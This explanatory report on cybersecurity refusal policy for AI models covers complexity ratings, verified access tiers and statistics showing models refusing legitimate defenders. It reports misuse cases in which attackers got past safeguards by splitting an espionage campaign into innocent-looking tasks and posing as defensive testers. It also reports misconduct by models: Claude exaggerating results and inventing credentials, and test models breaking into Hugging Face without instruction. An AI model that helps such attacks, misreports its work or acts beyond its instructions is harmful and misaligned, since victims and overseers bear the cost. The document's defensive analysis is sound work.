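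### An espionage campaign made of ordinary tasks

Trials give everyone the same targets and a fixed amount of time. The best evidence about attackers who choose their own targets and timing comes from the companies that catch them. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations around the world. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state.

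The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from exploring a system to attacking it. In one sequence, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw, write an exploit and use it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

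The table gives likely complexity ratings for some of the tasks, using Linder and colleagues' definitions. Anthropic didn't rate them in this way.

| Task for Claude | Likely rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List the services running on a network | Apprentice | Common scanners do this by a standard method |
| Check which systems accept a stolen password | Apprentice | Repeats a routine login test |
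| Write an exploit for a flaw in a particular web service | Practitioner | Adapts a known technique to one target |
| Copy user accounts from a database and sort them | Apprentice | Uses ordinary database commands |
| Write up what has been found | Technical non-expert | Needs little security skill |

None of these tasks requires a new kind of attack. Anthropic says that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools and wrote code mainly to connect them to Claude. A rule that restricted only expert-level requests would probably have allowed most of the work.

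Each task also looked legitimate on its own, and a provider that rates requests one at a time can miss an attack split across several. The operators claimed to work for cybersecurity companies carrying out defensive tests, which again shows why stated purpose is a poor guide. Anthropic eventually noticed the campaign because of its sustained activity.

A rater who saw the whole operation would count the coordination as skilled work too, and Anthropic's later comparison with other attackers supports this. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, about as many as dozens of accounts that Anthropic considered medium-risk. The group stood out for the way it used an agent to link those techniques into a single operation.

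The campaign doesn't show that a beginner could do the same. The group was well-resourced and professionally organised, and it had built software to manage Claude's work. It also had to check the results, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, Claude reported finding passwords that didn't work. A novice might waste days on false results that a skilled team can quickly discard.

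### Attackers with less skill

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a less skilled attacker, a Russian-speaking individual or small group, broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These devices are firewalls, which control traffic entering and leaving a company's network. The campaign lasted from 11 January to 18 February 2026, so the attacker compromised about 15 devices a day.

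Amazon's investigators rated the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium. He looked for firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords. The investigators found no sign that he had exploited flaws in the firewalls themselves. He used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks, write scripts and organise the stolen data.

Most of this work would get a low complexity rating, since free tools for trying common passwords existed before language models. The consequences could still be serious. In some organisations, the attacker stole the complete database of login credentials. He also targeted backup servers, which criminals often do before demanding a ransom.

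The attacker did much worse against systems that had been updated or properly configured, and his notes record repeated failures there. The AI services gave him technically accurate commands, but he struggled to adapt them when conditions differed from the plan, and he couldn't repair an exploit that didn't work. He usually moved on to an easier victim. His trouble using accurate advice supports the discount for answers that need a skilled user.

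In AWS's informed opinion, an operation of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team, but AWS didn't measure the difference AI made. The attacker could have used existing password-guessing tools without AI, and AWS doesn't estimate how many devices he would have reached that way. Investigators saw so much of the operation because he had left his plans and stolen data on an unprotected server. Careful attackers are harder to study, so published cases may make AI-assisted criminals look less competent than they are.

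A second case from 2026 involved harder work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, who used Claude that spring to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist pursued 42 targets, got into at least 14, and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The activist then built a search engine that let others look up members of a political movement by name.

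Anthropic presents this case as an example of AI turning "low-level" activists into advanced attackers, but it doesn't separately assess this activist's skill. Someone who built a custom scanner and managed several AI agents may already have been a competent programmer. The case is good evidence that one person can now do a team's work, but weaker evidence that a complete novice can.

The activist also used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for building websites. The exploit worked on at least four victims' sites. This work would probably get an expert rating, so a complexity rule might have restricted it. But the rule could have missed much of the rest of the campaign, such as organising stolen records and building the search engine.

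An earlier case shows a more direct gain in expertise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. Developing ransomware is practitioner-level work on UK AISI's scale, so the model seems to have supplied skills well above the seller's own, which is the kind of help complexity ratings are designed to catch.

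These reports come from companies that choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that the cases in its 2026 report are the most notable it found and aren't typical misuse. The reports can show that a kind of attack is possible, but not how common it is.

### Whether skilled attackers are the riskiest

For each of the 832 banned accounts, Anthropic calculated a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues then removed the attacker's technical skill from the score, so that it wouldn't be compared with itself, and checked how closely skill was related to the rest.

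The correlation between attackers' skill and the rest of Anthropic's risk score was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared), so skill is a weak predictor of how risky Anthropic considers an attacker's use of AI.

This result supports the decision to leave the user's skill out of the complexity rating, but it doesn't show whether complexity predicts harm. To test that, Anthropic would have to rate the complexity of each account's requests and compare those ratings with the damage the account caused.

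The strongest sign of a high-risk account was lateral movement, or going from one computer to others inside a network. Only 54 accounts used Claude for this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Some of that difference comes from the scoring method, because Anthropic counts the model's contribution and the potential impact, and both tend to be greater once an attacker is inside a network. Even so, the difference suggests that it matters whether the model is preparing an attack or taking part in one. Checking a stolen password on a live network may be simple, but it does more immediate damage than answering a difficult question about theory.

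The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the increase. They also saw more low- and mid-skilled attackers using models during live operations, as one would expect from RAND's follow-up.

### Speed, scale and automation

In its 2026 report, Anthropic judges uplift by whether AI increased an attacker's speed, scale or depth. A complexity rating relates most closely to depth. It barely reflects speed or scale, because a password-guessing script gets the same rating whether the attacker runs it on one firewall or 600.

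Speed can make an attack more likely to succeed. Suppose a company's security team takes five hours to notice an intrusion and shut it down. An attacker who needs eight hours to reach the customer database will fail, but one who uses the same techniques and needs only three will succeed. Anthropic describes an intrusion in which criminals went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment.

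Scale can turn a low success rate into many victims. GTG-1002 got into only a handful of its roughly 30 targets, but if people did 10–20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The increase would be smaller if people had to spend more time checking for Claude's mistakes or if the group ran out of worthwhile targets. Anthropic also points out that cheaper attacks make it worthwhile to pursue victims who were previously not worth the effort, so small firms that were safe because they had little to steal may no longer be safe.

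Automation also lets an attack continue without anyone watching. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 had agents check whether security products could detect its malware. If a product detected it, the agents changed the malware and tested it again until it passed. When security companies learn to recognise old tools, attackers normally have to spend time and money on new ones. The agents reduced the time and money this group had to spend, even though each change might have been modest.

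Expert work can be automated too. Another group, GTG-10007, had agents searching for unknown flaws in network equipment around the clock, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible discoveries in a month. A complexity rule would apply to each request because this research takes expertise. But a researcher's question about one device would get the same rating as a request from a system that examined devices continuously.

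Linder and colleagues' ratings for offensive risk and offensive action contribution can capture some of this, but a provider may not be able to tell from a single request how many targets the attacker has or how long an agent will run. Its usage records can show more, including how many systems an agent contacts and how many hours it works without a person stepping in.

A more automated attack doesn't always do more harm. Anthropic found that people had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it investigated. A skilled person who uses a model for just one step could steal a government's records, and an unattended agent might scan thousands of well-protected systems and achieve nothing. Providers therefore need to estimate the damage separately from how much of the work the model does by itself.

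## Turning the rating into a refusal rule

A high complexity rating can be a reason to refuse a request or to answer it. Suppose someone asks a model to work out how malware got past an organisation's antivirus software. An attacker could use the answer to build malware that does the same. But the person who maintains a small charity's computers may have no other way to find out before the intruder returns.

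Linder and colleagues therefore count complexity on both sides of their framework. A simple formula shows why the rating can't settle a refusal alone:

net benefit of answering = (defenders × their uplift × value of each success) − (attackers × their uplift × harm of each success)

Suppose 990 defenders and 10 attackers make the same request. Each success is worth $200 to a defender, and each successful attack does $10,000 of harm. If the request is simple and the answer raises everyone's chance of success by 0.05, defenders gain $9,900 and attackers do $5,000 of harm, so the net benefit is $4,900. If the request is complex and the answer raises everyone's chance by 0.50, the gain and the harm are both ten times as large, and the net benefit is $49,000. The provider should answer both requests, but it should refuse both if each successful attack would do $30,000 of harm.

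If complexity raises uplift equally for attackers and defenders, it increases both the good and the harm from answering without changing which is greater. The increase may not be equal, though. An attacker can try an unreliable answer on many targets, while a defender who applies a wrong fix may break the organisation's own systems. But a defender can show the model source code and settings that an attacker can't see. The trials by Meta and RAND tested only attacks, so they can't show which side gains more.

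Complexity is more useful for deciding how carefully to check users. Suppose a check costs $20 per person, or $20,000 for the whole group, and stops all ten attackers without turning away any defenders. If each attack causes $10,000 of harm, the check prevents $50,000 of harm on the complex request, which justifies its cost, but only $5,000 on the simple one. Real checks make mistakes, but they are still easier to justify when an answer would make a large difference to attackers.

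### Three example policies

Linder and colleagues illustrate their framework with three policies, none of which they recommend. Each policy is a decision tree, a sequence of questions about a request's ratings that ends in a decision to comply or refuse.

The strictest tree has two questions:

1. Is the offensive risk low? If not, refuse.
2. Is the defensive benefit at least moderate? If not, refuse. Otherwise, comply.

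Linder and colleagues say this policy would certainly be too restrictive. For example, it would refuse the request to review an organisation's DNS settings because they rate its risk as medium, even though the model would contribute almost nothing to an attack.

The other two trees use all five ratings. One is fairly permissive, and the other falls between it and the strictest tree. The table shows some of the decisions for requests with a meaningful contribution and medium risk.

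| Complexity | Defensive benefit | Expected frequency | Permissive | Intermediate | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice | Significant | Quite common | Comply | Comply | Refuse |
| Practitioner | Significant | Quite common | Comply | Comply | Refuse |
| Expert | Significant | Quite common | Comply | Comply | Refuse |
| Expert | Moderate | Quite common | Comply | Refuse | Refuse |
| Apprentice | Significant | Quite uncommon | Comply | Refuse | Refuse |

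The first three rows differ only in complexity, and under each policy they all lead to the same decision. This is inevitable under the strictest tree, which has no question about complexity and leads to refusal of all medium-risk requests at the first question. The other two trees include a question about complexity, so complexity presumably changes the decision for some other combination of ratings. Under the intermediate policy, lowering the benefit or the frequency is enough to turn an acceptance into a refusal.

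Linder and colleagues compare the policies on eleven combinations of ratings. A rule that doesn't use complexity would reproduce all eleven of the intermediate policy's decisions. Under this rule, the model complies if the risk is low and refuses if it is high. If the risk is medium, it complies only when the benefit is significant and either legitimate users often make the request or the model contributes almost nothing to an attack. The permissive policy refuses only one of the eleven combinations, which has high risk and negligible benefit.

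These examples suggest that complexity can be part of a policy and still affect very few decisions. A provider can check how much complexity matters in its own policy by changing one rating at a time and counting how many decisions change. If complexity rarely matters, the provider may not need to put much effort into rating it precisely.

Such a test can also reveal mistakes. Linder and colleagues list a request with low risk and moderate benefit as refused under the strictest policy, but the policy they describe should allow it. Either the tree has another condition or the table contains an error.

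### Two requests that differ only in complexity

Linder and colleagues also give pairs of requests that a hypothetical policy might treat differently because of one rating. In the pair for complexity, the policy allows the apprentice-level export of customer records and refuses the expert-level security testing tool discussed earlier.

A counterfactual argument supports this result. The first user already has the database password and could export the records in a few minutes without a model, so a refusal might achieve little. The second user would get a program that can attack any company's systems given only a network address, and many people who want such a program couldn't write one.

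But the policy still sorts the two requests badly. The export could expose every customer's details, and the user has asked the agent to skip the approval process that might stop it. The testing tool tries well-known attacks and reports which protections work, so refusing it mostly hurts a development team that wants to fix its own systems.

Much of the problem comes from the ratings other than complexity. Linder and colleagues give both requests a high defensive benefit, but sending customer records to an analytics firm doesn't protect anyone. (They define four benefit levels, and "high" isn't one of them, so the label may come from an earlier version of the scale.) If the export's benefit were rated negligible, a policy could refuse it however simple it was, so accurate ratings would make refusals depend less on complexity.

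A plain yes or no also doesn't suit either request. The provider could ask the first user to get the missing approval and the second to prove that the company owns the systems it wants to test.

### Responses between yes and no

Irregular's 2024 post included monitoring and verification as alternatives to simply answering or refusing a request. They deal with different risks. Monitoring means answering the request and watching what the account does next. It suits simple tasks that become dangerous when someone repeats them, such as trying common passwords on hundreds of firewalls. It may prevent many later break-ins, though it can't prevent the first.

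Verification means checking a user's identity, employer or right to test a system before answering. It suits difficult work where a single good answer could do serious damage, but it delays honest users and excludes some who can't produce the right documents.

A model can also give a partial answer, such as explaining a flaw and how to fix it without writing a program to exploit it. Linder and colleagues suggest that partial answers could reduce risk while keeping some value for users. Such answers work best if the model withholds the part that takes the most skill. If writing the exploit is easy once someone has found the flaw, leaving it out won't stop a competent attacker.

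A provider can also vary its response by account. In September 2026, OpenAI said that Astra refuses a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. OpenAI trained the model so that this boundary can move for flagged users. If the flags depend on an account's past behaviour, they rely on something harder to fake than a user's claim to be a security researcher. An attacker can still open a new account, so flagging works better alongside identity checks.

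### An example policy

The table below is one way to combine complexity with offensive risk. "Monitor" means allow and monitor, and "verify" means allow after verification.

| Complexity | Negligible or low risk | Medium risk | High risk | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert or apprentice | Allow | Monitor | Verify | Refuse |
| Practitioner | Allow | Verify | Verify | Refuse |
| Expert | Monitor | Verify | Refuse | Refuse |

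The provider finds the starting response in the table and then makes up to three adjustments:

- Move one step towards "allow" if the model would contribute little or nothing to an attack.
- Move one step towards "refuse" if the defensive benefit is negligible.
- Move one step towards "refuse" if the model would act on a live system and not just give advice.

Critical-risk requests stay at "refuse" regardless of the adjustments. The next table applies the policy to some requests from earlier sections. All ratings come from Linder and colleagues except the benefit rating for the export.

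| Request | Starting response | Adjustments | Final response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run an antivirus scan | Allow | Looser for no contribution, stricter for live action | Allow |
| Review DNS settings | Verify | Looser for almost no contribution | Monitor |
| Explain start-up persistence on Windows | Allow | Stricter for negligible benefit | Monitor |
| Explain start-up persistence on a Meraki device | Verify | Stricter for negligible benefit | Refuse |
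| Export customer records without approval | Monitor | Stricter for live action and for negligible benefit | Refuse |
| Write a tool that tests for known attacks | Verify | None | Verify |

The starting response changes by up to three steps between the lowest and highest risk, but by at most one between the lowest and highest complexity. This follows from the formula at the start of the section, because greater offensive risk increases only the harm from an attack, while greater complexity can increase what both attackers and defenders gain.

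The table also makes some disagreements between raters harmless. Practitioner and expert requests get the same response at medium risk, so raters don't have to decide whether the testing tool's breadth makes it expert-level. The choice between an apprentice and a practitioner rating still matters at that risk level, because it determines whether the user has to go through verification.

The Meraki result is the most questionable because a network engineer may have a good reason to ask about start-up programs. A provider with many such customers might rate the benefit higher and ask for verification instead.

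The table doesn't include how often users are expected to make each kind of request, but a provider can use that frequency to check whether the policy is practical. If legitimate users make a certain "verify" request thousands of times a day, the provider may need to monitor those requests instead or verify users once for a whole group of tasks. Before launch, the provider should also test the policy on past conversations to see how many legitimate users would be delayed or turned away under each cell.

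### Advising and executing

Linder and colleagues also suggest distinguishing between assisting a user with guidance or code and acting on the user's behalf. A provider might let a model explain how to change a firewall's rules but not let an agent change them. The two requests can look identical under the five ratings.

RAND's follow-up study supports treating execution more strictly than advice, because an agent does most of the work that a person following a chatbot's advice would have to do. Execution can therefore provide more uplift at the same level of complexity.

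The ratings already cover part of the distinction. Linder and colleagues illustrate the levels of offensive action contribution by extending one request about a company's code. Checking the code for typing errors contributes almost nothing to an attack, and looking for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing an exploit is a meaningful contribution, while finding targets on the internet and running the exploit against them is full or nearly full automation. In another example, they say a review of access permissions carries less risk because the user doesn't ask the agent to make the changes. A provider that adds a separate penalty for execution should check that it isn't counting the same danger twice.

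A complete ban on execution would also have weaknesses. An attacker could ask for a script and have an open-weight agent run it, while a defender would lose an agent that can apply a hundred security updates overnight. Campbell and colleagues point out that a defensive agent may fail silently when a model refuses. A person can rephrase the question or do the job by hand, but the agent might report that it has secured a computer when it hasn't.

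Limiting what an agent can do without approval may be better. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) encourages security customers to use a system that automatically reviews any action needing extra permissions before the agent takes it. The review can block actions with a significant risk of destruction. This lets an agent read logs freely while a second system checks any attempt to delete them.

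Execution also gives the provider more information than advice does. A script could be run against any system, but a provider can often see which system an agent is connecting to. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* bases its refusal rules on this information.

### Rules based on the target

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* divides targets into three groups. An agent should always refuse offensive work on "red" targets, which belong to government, healthcare, the power grid or transport. It should always help with "green" targets, such as hacking puzzles and practice servers. Everything else is "yellow", and the decision depends on context.

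For these groups, neither skill nor uplift affects the decision to refuse. An agent should refuse to attack a hospital's login page whether the method takes a beginner five minutes or an expert five weeks. This rule makes sense when any success could be disastrous, and it matches the critical-risk column in the example policy. But it prevents a hospital's own security team from using an agent to test its defences, unless the provider makes an exception.

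Most cybersecurity work is currently yellow, and the framework leaves the rule for that group to future research. Complexity could help set that rule. For example, an agent that can't tell who owns an ordinary company's website might run a standard check but ask for proof of permission before developing a new exploit.

The framework also asks agents to examine a target before deciding, because a web address can be misleading. In one test, researchers put simple practice servers behind the addresses of real websites. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every time, although the servers were harmless. In a harder test with realistic pages, the eight models both examined the environment and refused in only 18 of 800 attempts. The models were therefore far from following the proposed rules, and a provider can't assume a written rule will work without testing it.

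### Anthropic's four categories

In the rules it published for Fable 5, Anthropic sorts requests mainly by the kind of activity.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, hiding from security software, copying out stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, moving between computers in a network | Block until Anthropic has better access controls |
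| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Penetration testing is a simulated attack that a system's owner has agreed to. Anthropic puts it in the high-risk group because it differs from a crime in who does the work and with whose permission. For prohibited activities, Anthropic judges that attackers would gain far more than defenders. It acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of them, such as evading detection, but blocks them because they can do so much harm and often appear in real attacks.

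Complexity has little influence on these categories. The apprentice-level request to copy files from cloud storage and delete the logs would probably count as prohibited, as would Linder and colleagues' expert-level script for copying documents without detection. Reverse-engineering malware can require years of training, but Anthropic treats it as benign because it mainly helps defenders.

Skill and uplift affect some of the boundaries. For example, the high-risk group includes high-uplift vulnerability finding, while the benign group includes fixing simple flaws and discussing security practices taught in schools or described on Wikipedia. So Anthropic applies the counterfactual argument to general knowledge but still blocks simple malware.

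The "safety margin" is the set of benign and low-risk requests that Anthropic blocks so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous and the rest are harmless. A classifier with a narrow margin might block 90 dangerous requests and 99 harmless ones, while one with a wide margin might block 98 dangerous requests and 990 harmless ones. The wider margin stops eight more dangerous requests but blocks 891 more harmless ones, or about 111 for each additional dangerous request.

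That could be worthwhile if the eight requests were for attacks on power stations but not if they were for ordinary port scans. A provider could therefore use a wider margin where the offensive risk is higher. Complexity is a less reliable guide to how wide the margin should be, because wrongly blocking a complex request also harms a defender more.

Anthropic lets selected partners use stronger capabilities through Project Glasswing, in which Cloudflare tested Mythos Preview on its own code. Under the published rules, however, Fable 5 users could not unlock penetration testing by proving their identity.

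### OpenAI's verified access

OpenAI's basic rules don't mention complexity, so they prohibit unauthorised attacks even if they require little technical skill. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* prohibit using its services to destroy, compromise or breach another person's system. For security customers, OpenAI also has a Cyber Abuse Policy, which prohibits dual-use work that is malicious, unauthorised or beyond what the system's owner has permitted.

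A model can't confirm from a prompt that a user has permission, so OpenAI relies partly on verified access. In February 2026, it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme with automated identity checks for individuals, and later added higher tiers for people who could show they were defenders. By the end of November, OpenAI offered three levels of access under the name Daybreak.

| Access | Typical work | Who can get it |
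|---|---|---|
| Standard | Secure code review, patching and planning for likely threats | Ordinary users |
| Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response and sorting reported flaws by importance | Approved individuals and organisations |
| Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research | Approved businesses and other large organisations |

The tiers roughly follow complexity, since Red covers work that usually needs specialists, but they also depend on whether the work is offensive. Responding to a serious break-in can take as much expertise as causing one, yet OpenAI places incident response in Blue.

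The strength of the model matters too. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has approval for Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. A complexity rating, by contrast, stays the same whichever model the user chooses. Both are worth considering because a stronger model is more likely to answer a difficult request correctly.

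According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the general release of Astra will review and patch code but refuse to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows an attacker could use a flaw. Many such programs are simple, so this restriction is closer to a rule about the type of output than a limit on complexity.

An applicant's skill can also affect access. OpenAI may ask about an organisation's cybersecurity capabilities, and it considers whether the applicant can strengthen the wider security community. A company that protects thousands of others could do more good with a powerful model than a small charity, but someone at the charity might gain more from each answer and find it harder to qualify. If most expert-level help goes to people who are already experts, much of its defensive benefit is lost.

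Verification also achieves little if the model still refuses. In August, OpenAI tested how often its models completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login check or gaining higher permissions on a computer.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

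Blue removed the separate systems that screened requests, but GPT-5.6 Sol had still learned to refuse this kind of work, so OpenAI had to train another model to change that. The test, which OpenAI designed, measures whether a model responds, but not whether the response works or whether the people with access deserve it.

Verified users can also misuse a model or lose control of their accounts. OpenAI therefore monitors use and requires legal declarations. Since September, it has also required individual Daybreak users to sign in with a physical security key. Approval doesn't turn on the wider permissions automatically, and customers may not pass them on to their own users.

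### What refusals cost defenders

A study of a student defence competition shows what can go wrong when models decide whether to help without reliable checks. In the study, carried out by the AI data company Scale AI, Campbell and colleagues sorted the 2,390 requests, all from legitimate defenders, into eight kinds of task. They identified refusals by recurring phrases, such as "I can't assist", and also counted answers that avoided giving practical help.

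The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests to strengthen a system's settings, 34.3% of those about malware analysis, 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities and none of those about reading logs.

The study didn't rate complexity, but the models' refusals don't seem to follow it closely. Strengthening a system often means working through a standard checklist, while interpreting logs from a real attack can be very difficult. The wording of requests mattered more, as the models refused 30.5% of those with attack vocabulary and 11.2% of the others.

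The models seem to have learned to refuse requests whose meaning resembles an attack, and probably aren't relying on a list of forbidden words. Campbell and colleagues trained one program to predict refusals from the overall meaning of each request and another to predict them from only attack vocabulary and claims of permission. Given one refused request and one answered request, the first program would pick out the refused one about 83% of the time and the second 57%, where guessing would get 50%. Refusing on this basis affects defenders badly because they have to discuss attacks in order to stop them.

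The refusal counts are uncertain. Three researchers checked 200 responses by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the automatic method marked 50%. The true refusal rate may still be higher than the published one, although Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. Their agreement figures imply that 65 of the 100 responses the method marked were real refusals and that it missed 5 among the other 100. The method marked 12.2% of responses in the whole study. If the same error rates apply there, the true refusal rate is 12.2% × 0.65 + 87.8% × 0.05, or about 12.3%, because the false alarms and missed refusals nearly cancel out. This estimate could easily be off by a few percentage points, since the sample contained only five missed refusals.

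Professional defenders have similar complaints about newer models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models have refused many of them at high rates. Security researchers also told OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was meant for their work, kept refusing them. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps says that model's successor took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose to publish his comment with the launch, so it is weak evidence about the typical customer, but it shows how much time a skilled team could lose to a refusal.

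Both developers accept that they block legitimate work. OpenAI responds by giving approved defenders wider access. Anthropic says it would prefer to allow many of the requests in its safety margin and may adjust the classifiers as it learns from their use. It also plans to keep blocking high-risk work until it can give access only to people it trusts.

These replies don't help everyone. Independent researchers can apply for Daybreak Blue but not Red, even if they find serious flaws for a living. Approval isn't automatic, so an organisation that applies during an attack may get access too late. Providers could reduce this problem by approving small organisations in advance and by letting anyone get help with containing an intrusion, however much expertise the answer requires.

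## Writing the rule before models can do the work

Linder and colleagues designed their framework to let a provider decide who should get an answer to a request before any model can fulfil it. This is possible because a complexity rating doesn't depend on what current models can do.

A provider that based its policy in March 2025 only on what its model could do would have had no reason to mention expert-level hacking, because no model had yet completed one of the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) expert tasks. By April 2026, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. A provider that based its policy on technical complexity could have written a rule for expert-level hacking in March 2025 and had about a year to train a classifier, set up identity checks and fix mistakes.

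That provider wouldn't have needed to predict when models would reach expert level. It would still have needed to imagine the requests in enough detail to judge who would make them and what harm could follow, which is difficult when nobody has seen a model do the work.

### Five steps for planning ahead

Linder and colleagues state the aim but don't give a procedure. The five steps below are one possible procedure, applied to a single example. A user asks an agent to break into a company's network, stay hidden from its security team for a month, and report which defences failed. Companies pay specialists for exercises like this, so the request is dual-use. Suppose the provider's model can't do it yet.

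**1. The provider can list request types at every level.** It can draw a grid with the six steps of an attack chain down the side and the four levels of complexity along the top. Experts then try to write a request for each of the 24 boxes, including requests the model would fail at. An empty box may mean that no such work exists or that nobody has thought about it. The month-long exercise covers every step of an attack, so it goes under "expert" in an extra row for whole operations.

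**2. Decide each type by user tier.** Linder and colleagues suggest tiers that run from basic registration to a full identity check, and they leave the policy for each tier to future work. For the month-long exercise, the decisions might look like this:

| User | While the model can't do the work | Once it can |
|---|---|---|
| Basic account | Explain how such exercises work, but refuse to run one | The same |
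| Verified security professional | Help to plan an exercise and write the report | The same, plus trial runs on practice networks |
| Approved organisation that has proved it owns the network | Let the agent try, with ordinary monitoring | Let the agent run, with a person approving each move to a new system |

**3. Deciding when the rule applies.** The rule for basic accounts always applies. The extra approval for organisations applies only once a test shows that the model can do the work.

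An always-on rule can't arrive too late, but it wrongly blocks some legitimate requests while the model is still too weak to help an attacker. A trigger rule avoids that cost but leaves a gap if the provider notices the new ability late. A rough comparison is:

cost of an always-on rule = months until the model can do the work × cost of wrongful refusals per month

cost of a trigger rule = months between the model being able to do the work and the rule starting × harm per month

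Suppose wrongful refusals cost defenders $4,000 a month, and unrestricted help would cause $50,000 of harm a month once the model can do the work. If the model gains that ability in six months, the always-on rule costs $24,000 by then, while a trigger rule that starts two months late costs $100,000. The trigger rule is cheaper only if the provider starts it within about two weeks of the model gaining the ability. But if the ability is three years away, the always-on rule costs $144,000, and even the trigger rule that starts two months late is cheaper.

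A provider that can't guess how soon models will be able to do the work can run the classifier without letting it block anything. The provider can then see how many requests the rule would have stopped, and the classifier is ready when a model reaches the trigger.

**4. Experts can test the rule by writing requests.** They might write 100 versions of the month-long exercise and 100 similar requests that the provider wants to allow, such as "check whether our logs would reveal a hidden account". Some of these experts should not have helped write the rule, because its authors will tend to use the wording they had in mind. Even if the classifier catches all 100 restricted requests, it could still miss about 3% of such requests in general.

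**5. Review date.** UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would multiply by about 1.6 in three months and by almost six in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend, so a yearly review would be too slow. The provider could review the rule every three months and whenever it has a new model version.

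The rule should also state what happens if nobody carries out the review. In this example, the wider permissions for approved organisations could lapse until someone does, so the provider can't keep them in force by forgetting the review date.

### Thresholds that apply to a whole model

AI developers already plan ahead in another way, by setting capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. These are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI doesn't release a model at the High level until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

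| | Capability threshold | Complexity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | A whole model | One request |
| Evidence needed | Tests of what the model can do | The content of the request |
| Decides | How to develop, protect and release the model | Whether to answer, and on what conditions |
| Main gap | Doesn't settle which requests to refuse | Doesn't cover actions that nobody requested |

A model's Critical level doesn't determine how it should respond to a request for an antivirus scan or an exploit. A complexity rule can separate those two requests but can't stop a model from acting on its own. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during internal tests in July 2026. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and nobody had told them to target the site.

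Capability thresholds and request rules work well together, because a request rule can take effect when a model reaches a capability threshold. The provider would write both in advance and test the model only once.

### What the 2026 tests showed

UK AISI's results by skill level show how quickly models can become able to do work that was beyond them when a rule was written. The table combines UK AISI's figures with the apprentice result for Mythos Preview reported in UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*

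| Test | Earlier models | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice tasks | Under 9% in late 2023, about 50% by late 2025 | Over 85% |
| Expert tasks | None completed before April 2025 | 73% |
| 32-step attack on a company network | Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps | Averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of 10 runs |

The apprentice and expert percentages aren't directly comparable. UK AISI let models use up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) on each apprentice task and up to 50 million on each expert task. The institute built the longer network attack because the expert tasks test one skill at a time.

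In May, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the network attack in 6 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six could be luck, since two equally good models that each finish about half their runs would differ by three or more runs about 26% of the time. The second simulated network, Cooling Tower, gives stronger evidence of progress, because the earlier version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete it and the newer one did in 3 of 10 runs.

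A provider's choice of trigger would have affected when its rule began:

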